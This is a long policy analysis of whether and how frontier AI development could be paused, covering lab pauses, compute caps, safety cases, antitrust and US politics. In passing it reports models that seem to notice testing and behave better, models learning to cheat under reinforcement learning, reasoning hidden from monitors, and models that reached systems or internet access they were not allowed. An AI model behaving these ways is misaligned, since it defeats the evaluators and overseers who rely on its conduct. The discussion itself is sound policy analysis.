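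These medians are highly uncertain. The two longest also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The 14-day figures assume that the company always observes the wait.

The first row is the most discouraging for anyone who wants to halt only training runs. Anthropic has delayed a run by at least six weeks while its research continues. In the group's model, that 42-day delay sets progress back by only two or three days, about 6% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because the researchers spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run starts late but from a better position. A 14-day wait delays the first milestone by about 14 days and the second by about 28, because the waits add up over successive models.

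These delays look small next to the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% research cap, but the comparison is loose because their estimate is rougher and concerns the intelligence explosion. All of the figures come from people who expect automation very soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in May 2027, and colleagues put it later that year. If Kokotajlo's date is right, a rule that starts in April would have about a month to work before that milestone.

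### A block on models without a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring a safety case works as a conditional pause for a single company, which must stop at a stated level of capability until it can make that argument. Evaluators have to measure what the model can do and judge whether the company can control it and keep thieves from copying it. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block public releases, as well as training and use inside companies, when they pose an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to follow a set procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

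A company can meet the requirement by making its model safer, as intended, but it can also choose easy tests, write a persuasive document or dispute the results. Capability is hard to measure even without such tactics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some models also seem to recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

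OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tying such limits partly to pretraining loss. Companies would agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and no company would pass a level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The loss would summarise a broad range of abilities in one number, and companies could measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan finds loss useful for research but raises three objections to using it as a limit. Loss does not measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss could have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while allowing o3, which had a worse loss but scored 149. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how training ends, since customers do not pay for loss. To look worse on general capability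 tests, they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan's last objection applies to any limit on large training runs. Companies that cannot improve the large run may put a smaller model through much heavier reinforcement learning, where it can learn to cheat if the reward is badly designed. Anthropic put four recent models through the same batch of post-training, and the larger ones behaved better in automated tests, with scores for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence, because Fable also seemed to be the most aware of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Kaplan accepts that this happens. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and also track general capability after training, the ability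 to evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does.

### Compute caps or safety thresholds

Lifland and Amodei disagree about which of these limits is more promising. Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power used for research, and another of their posts is titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

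Lifland expects constant arguments over which models to block, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to settle them. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. A compute cap is easier to enforce because officials don't have to decide whether a model is safe, though someone still has to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

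If the tests work, a threshold stops only dangerous models, and a company that solves its safety problems can continue. A compute cap also holds back harmless research, and it gives a company that does excellent safety work no more room than a careless one. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices, so it makes sense to reward those choices. Lifland, who expects safety to take many years, sees more value in a rule that slows everyone down in the meantime.

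Compute caps and thresholds differ most when the evaluators are wrong. A threshold does nothing to slow a dangerous model that passes its tests, whereas a compute cap would at least have delayed it, though a cap also needlessly delays the benefits of safe models. Someone who trusts today's tests should therefore lean towards thresholds, but METR's report gives some reason not to trust those tests very far.

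The two camps still agree on a lot. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), posted under the forum names elifland and romeo, rates research caps as about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, it would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period or freeze does more in the long run. But it considers the difference small enough that, if one turned out to be significantly more feasible, its supporters should push for it.

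Feasibility may well determine what a worldwide pause should limit. Inspectors can check a cap on training compute largely by counting chips and hours, but the cap will become less effective as algorithms improve, unless research slows too. To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would have to look through the job logs of companies in rival countries.

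## Whether AI companies can stop on their own

A company can halt its own training without waiting for a law or treaty. Two did so in a small way in 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and Anthropic postponed a large run. People disagree about whether this is encouraging, because the companies had strong reasons to keep the stops short.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The scores below are made up and combine everything a company cares about, including profit and not causing a disaster. A's score comes first in each pair.

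| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together (a payoff of 3 each) than race together (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a frightening accident convinces both companies that the winner of a race might lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2. A now does best by copying B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the chance that B slows, A expects 3p from slowing and 1 + p from racing, so it should slow if p is above one half. If investors would punish a company for slowing alone, lowering its score in that case from 0 to −2, p would have to be above three quarters.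 Fear can therefore make a joint slowdown possible, but each company still needs good reason to trust the other to slow, and stronger reason if its investors are impatient.

Some defenders of Anthropic argue roughly that a company safer than its rivals should not stop alone. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a user called RogerDearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves fast itself, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is right, but every company can make the same argument. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot each be safer than the other, so if both race for this reason, at least one of them is mistaken.

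### What makes stopping easier or harder

In 2026, the push to slow down came mostly from fear. Over the summer, several companies disclosed security incidents in which their models got into systems they should not have reached. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Amodei wanted to slow down partly because of the most serious incident, at OpenAI, and partly because AI progress had sped up. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

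Employees have some power too, because companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Staff can also leave, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, which must hurt a company that recruits on its reputation for safety.

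The July letter on pacing was the largest show of staff opinion. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The payoff table suggests a fair reply, which is that a company can sensibly want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first. But the signatories asked nothing of their own employers in the letter, and some useful steps would slow a company down very little.

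Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not, because racing is worth less if a court would make the company pay for the damage its models do. This works for moderate accidents, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little further deterrence once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets.

Investors and spending commitments make it harder for AI companies to stop. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was also heading for a listing in August (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). AI companies also commit to paying for chips and data centres years in advance, and they owe that money whether or not they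 use the chips for training.

It is less clear how severely shareholders would punish a pause. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical future pause that costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. At that rate, six weeks would cost $84 billion, slightly more than the company raised in November. Nolan reports that when Anthropic announced a six-week delay, its shares rose by about 7% as the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. Shareholders may also have thought that six weeks was too short to matter. Still, shareholders evidently do not punish every delay, contrary to executives who say the market would never allow one.

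### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it dropped the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the policy that replaced it, as the LessWrong essay describes it, Anthropic must delay development if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it can make that argument or has used up its lead. If Anthropic had no lead, it would not have to delay at all.

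OpenAI still had a promise of this kind. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development of any model whose hacking abilities reached a level the company calls "Critical". In August, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then paused development over safety for the first time.

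OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI secured its research systems and monitored more of its training. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on Astra that already met the new security rules. Afterward, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold because it wanted more evidence that the models would behave well.

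OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If computing power limits that work, the company now needs twelve months to do what used to take ten. Over a year, the monitoring might therefore slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

Anthropic, which had withdrawn its own promise to pause before anything could trigger it, did not follow. It cited a 186-page risk report and said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping" and added that OpenAI was rewriting the policy that had contained its promise. OpenAI began that revision soon after the promise was triggered.

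In September, Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access, a permanent place inside it. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

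Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They hardly slow a company down, which is probably why Anthropic could start alone, but they could matter a great deal to the other two steps. A company in the payoff table needs to know whether its rival has really slowed, and an evaluator inside the rival could tell it.

Like Altman, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backed the plan's direction. Details have come more slowly. In October Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. In November, a week after Pachocki called for shared limits, OpenAI itself proposed them but did not say where the first threshold should be, according to *OpenAI proposes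 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

By then OpenAI had stopped a second time. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them involving tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as normal. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which this happened, planned a new one with more safety training, and said it might have to pause again.

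The halt ended on 1 October. OpenAI now does its frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Three days before the restart, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case as something to work towards, so a company could meet this requirement with much less than proof of safety.

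Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work that month and paused training it considered non-essential, according to 北京商报. On 30 November it announced a larger step, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and customers could still use every existing Claude model. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable.

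The delay will end when Anthropic decides that its security and alignment are good enough, and it may postpone the run again. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it is giving up. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent this time on post-training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would surely expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators would be a better safeguard than relying on a whistleblower, if they can see the training schedule and publish what they find.

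Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day waiting period for any model that "advances the frontier". This is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much more a company will accept if its rivals must do the same.

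### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies could agree to slow down together, but doing so might violate antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination that would help are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit production, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train nothing above a certain size, or to release nothing before a certain date, a customer could argue that they had limited production. Customers who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

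Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it may seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's ban on engineers bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

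Regulators have also pursued companies for holding back technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those cases concerned technology that protected the public. A judge might well view an agreement to delay potentially dangerous technology differently, but a company's lawyers could not promise that.

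Antitrust law leaves companies considerable freedom to slow down. Any of them may do so alone, and a rival that notices may follow, as long as they have not agreed on it. They may jointly ask the government for regulation, so the letter on pacing was legally safe, and they can usually share safety research. A public offer to stop if others stop is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms on which it would compete less aggressively on price. A pause for safety is very different, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review the announcement before it was made.

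*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails would stop some of its research and notify the others, who would stop related research too. They would all resume only once they reached certain safety thresholds. The first developer's decision to stop is lawful, but legal risk begins when its competitors promise in advance to join in. In the loosest version, every pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure, which is legally safer but gives each company less assurance that its rivals will stop.

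The Justice Department can say in a business review letter that it does not currently intend to challenge an agreement between companies to slow down, but it may change its mind, and the letter does not stop states or customers from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence in antitrust cases if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, and medical suppliers worked together under it during the pandemic. Congress designed it mainly to secure supplies, so using it to slow an industry down might lead to a lawsuit. Congress could also pass a specific antitrust exemption. The simplest approach would be a law ordering every company to slow down, because the companies would then not need to agree with each other. In all these cases, companies would still have to deal with Europe's separate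 competition law.

Governments have reason to be careful about giving such permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If the leading companies could legally agree on how fast everyone moves, they might choose limits that mainly hold back newcomers. Permission would also neither make companies want to slow down nor keep them from cheating. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring as well as coordination.

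### How long a company can stop

These events can support an optimistic reading. Before August, OpenAI had never paused development over safety, and within two months it had done so twice and abandoned a training run. Anthropic then delayed a run without being forced to by an incident, less than two weeks after selling shares to the public. Both companies can evidently stop valuable work quickly, and neither collapsed nor lost its investors. A government that wanted to impose a pause could cite this if a company claimed it couldn't stop.

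The pessimistic reading is based on how short the pauses are. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's should last at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it is giving up half its lead. The loss may be smaller, because OpenAI had just lost 25 days to its own pauses. If each company loses the same amount of progress per day of pausing, six weeks sets Anthropic back only 17 days relative to OpenAI. And if the AI Futures Project's model is right, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

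The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better, at least for a pause long enough to matter. Every stop so far has been shorter than a plausible lead, and most of the company's work has continued during it. Anthropic's policy lets it stop delaying once its lead is gone. OpenAI says that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But the people who would have to reach that conclusion have spent years working on the opposite assumption, and new shareholders have now invested $81 billion that depends on it.

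The evidence is only a few months old and comes from just two companies, at a time when neither was far ahead of the other. January will provide a better test. If Anthropic finds that its security still isn't good enough, and a rival has released a stronger model by then, it will have to choose between meeting its own standard and keeping up with that rival.

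## Public pressure and government action in the United States

If companies will voluntarily stop for only a few weeks, a government would have to order a longer halt. The United States matters most because most frontier AI companies are American. By September 2026, nearly two thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but no federal AI law authorizes an official to stop a training run.

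### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans chose "too quickly".

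Someone who gives that answer might want a six-month halt, a tax on data centres, or just fewer chatbots in their children's school. A CBS News poll published on 18 September addressed the question of a pause more directly. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow AI development, not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about something more like a moratorium, in a survey published with its superintelligence statement in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its choice of question deserves some caution. People may also find it easy to support prohibiting something that doesn't exist yet and that they don't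 use at work.

Vaguer questions get even more agreement. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. But President Trump also says "we can put guardrails", so a politician can agree with the 91% without supporting any limit on training.

Politicians also care less about how many people agree with a policy than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose a congresswoman wins a district of 100,000 voters by 53,000 to 47,000. Even if 64,000 voters think AI is moving too fast, she keeps her seat whatever she does about AI, as long as they vote as they would have anyway. But she loses it if 3,001 of her own voters switch to her opponent over the issue. So she has more reason to fear a small group that feels strongly, such as the neighbours of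 a planned data centre, than a large majority that votes on other issues.

Those voters also need someone to switch to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Another 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who wants AI slowed down but expects neither party to act will probably vote based on another issue.

People who agree that AI is developing too fast may not want the same thing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article worries mainly about self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. Halting frontier training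 would not necessarily keep those trucks off the road, and a law protecting truck drivers would not slow the training.

In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of American voters already preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up. That question differs too much from the recent ones to show a trend, but Congress has evidently been able to ignore such a majority for three years.

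### Campaigns for a halt

PauseAI tries to turn this general unease into a specific demand. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies and urge people to contact their legislators. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, relies more on well-known signatories. Even if all 134,015 people who signed its superintelligence statement were American voters, they would make up less than a tenth of 1% of those who voted in the 2024 presidential election. This comparison may understate the statement's influence, since a Nobel laureate's signature is meant to persuade other people, but legislators do consider how many voters support a cause.

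On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Some of the groups, such as Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, have no members whose support a US senator needs. The closest position in Congress is that of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

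Insiders seem to have moved Congress faster than campaigners did. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears, and within about a week legislators had started several new bipartisan efforts to regulate AI, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The summer's hacking incidents had already made Congress more receptive to regulation. Years of campaigning may also have helped by making the idea familiar before the incidents made it urgent, though nobody has measured that effect.

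### Election money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the elections directly, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

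The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. These figures come from an analysis of federal records by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost in June. The race might well have discouraged state legislators who were considering similar bills, although Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

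By the autumn, public opinion had made the AI industry's money a liability for the candidates it was meant to help, and the industry had become more cautious about spending it visibly. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had about $34 million in the bank. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke the disclosure rules.

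*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes a surge in pro-safety political spending. But little of this spending supported a pause. One of Public First's largest donors is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February and whose chief executive calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Candidates who win with that money have a reason to support testing and disclosure, but no obvious reason to support a pause.

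The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the industry's biggest general election bet in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a generous reading, because Republicans lost in many places that year, whether or not they had AI money. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

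In January the Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, though the presidency will not change hands. They will also be able to call company executives to testify and subpoena their records. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said in September that Congress should act so that "we can slow down", but he proposed no concrete steps. Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if the Democrats won.

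### Why Trump rejects a slowdown

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help with the risks, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not specify any.

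Trump went further the next day, calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and writing that nobody would stop AI during his term. He expected AI to do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, suggests that AI companies call for regulation because they want rules that hold back newer rivals and fear lawsuits if their products cause a damaging cyberattack (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He wrote that any company frightened by its own models can slow down, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

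The argument about China counts against an American halt that China does not join, but much less against one that binds both countries. Trump's belief that AI won't take over the world is a prediction, and a bad enough accident might change his mind. Sacks has a point about companies' motives, but it doesn't apply to campaigners with nothing to sell, and it doesn't account for what a company loses by slowing down alone. The economic argument may be the hardest to answer, because a pause would have an economic cost and Trump wants the growth while he is in office.

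In June, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for about two weeks because it feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Officials had to use export control law because no federal AI safety law existed. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to stopping a company from offering a model than to stopping it from training one. The ban shows that the administration was willing to interfere with a leading AI company, at least when it saw a specific security threat from a specific model.

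### An accord without penalties

Trump answered the alarm of September with a voluntary agreement. On the 29th he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

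- Internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone acts on them.

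The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

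None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go or how large a model it may train, so a company could follow them all and still double its training compute every few months. The outside auditors might still help with a later halt, because they would learn how to inspect a frontier company and the company would get used to their presence. But they report to the company's own board, so a rival deciding whether it is safe to slow down would not see their findings.

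The accord leaves room for binding rules. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress codified only these steps, it would make self-policing compulsory, which would be useful but far short of a pause.

### What Congress has considered

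On the same day as the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

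Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and spoke of a race with China.

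Cruz blocked a shortcut for the bill, but it could still have gone through the normal process, which required time on the Senate floor and 60 votes to end debate. Republican leaders controlled the floor, and there is no sign that Warner had the 60 votes. Cruz was also working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

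Warner's bill would not have paused AI development, because a company could still have trained any model and handed it over 45 days before selling it. The board might have used its enforceable standards to restrict training indirectly, for instance by requiring security that a company could not yet provide, but it would then have faced Cruz's objection again in court.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a human can activate, and the Republican senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill. A kill switch lets someone turn off a model that misbehaves, but it does not keep the company from training the next one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable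 for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's, or Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

Anthropic has been unusually active in proposing laws to regulate itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, its CEO, Amodei, described legislators as slow. He wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought still more aggressive regulation might become necessary.

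The bill Anthropic circulated privately was milder. Politico published it on 16 October, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to prove before a catastrophe, especially for a model still in training. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

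At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, so that AI never fully takes over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The first three would let the government see what companies are doing. Only the last two would make companies slow down, and they are the newest and least developed. A bill could easily include the first three, pass with the industry's support, and leave the others for later.

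Supporters of a halt may be counting on a crisis to break the deadlock. Solender points out that Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. But if Congress acted in a hurry, it would probably pass a bill that was already written. The existing bipartisan bills concern testing, monitoring and kill switches, so a crisis tomorrow would be more likely to lead to those measures than to a pause.

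### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. The legislature's original version also banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated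 amendments that removed the ban.

Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three laws lets an official stop a training run. An attorney general can take a company to court for failing to publish its framework or for hiding an incident. A company that publishes a framework, follows it and reports its incidents promptly can train a model of any size.

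California's SB 27 would cap computing power for research, making it the first state law to directly limit the pace of AI development. A strict enough cap would amount to a halt, and it would bind several of the leading companies, which are headquartered in the San Francisco area. But in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down fully.

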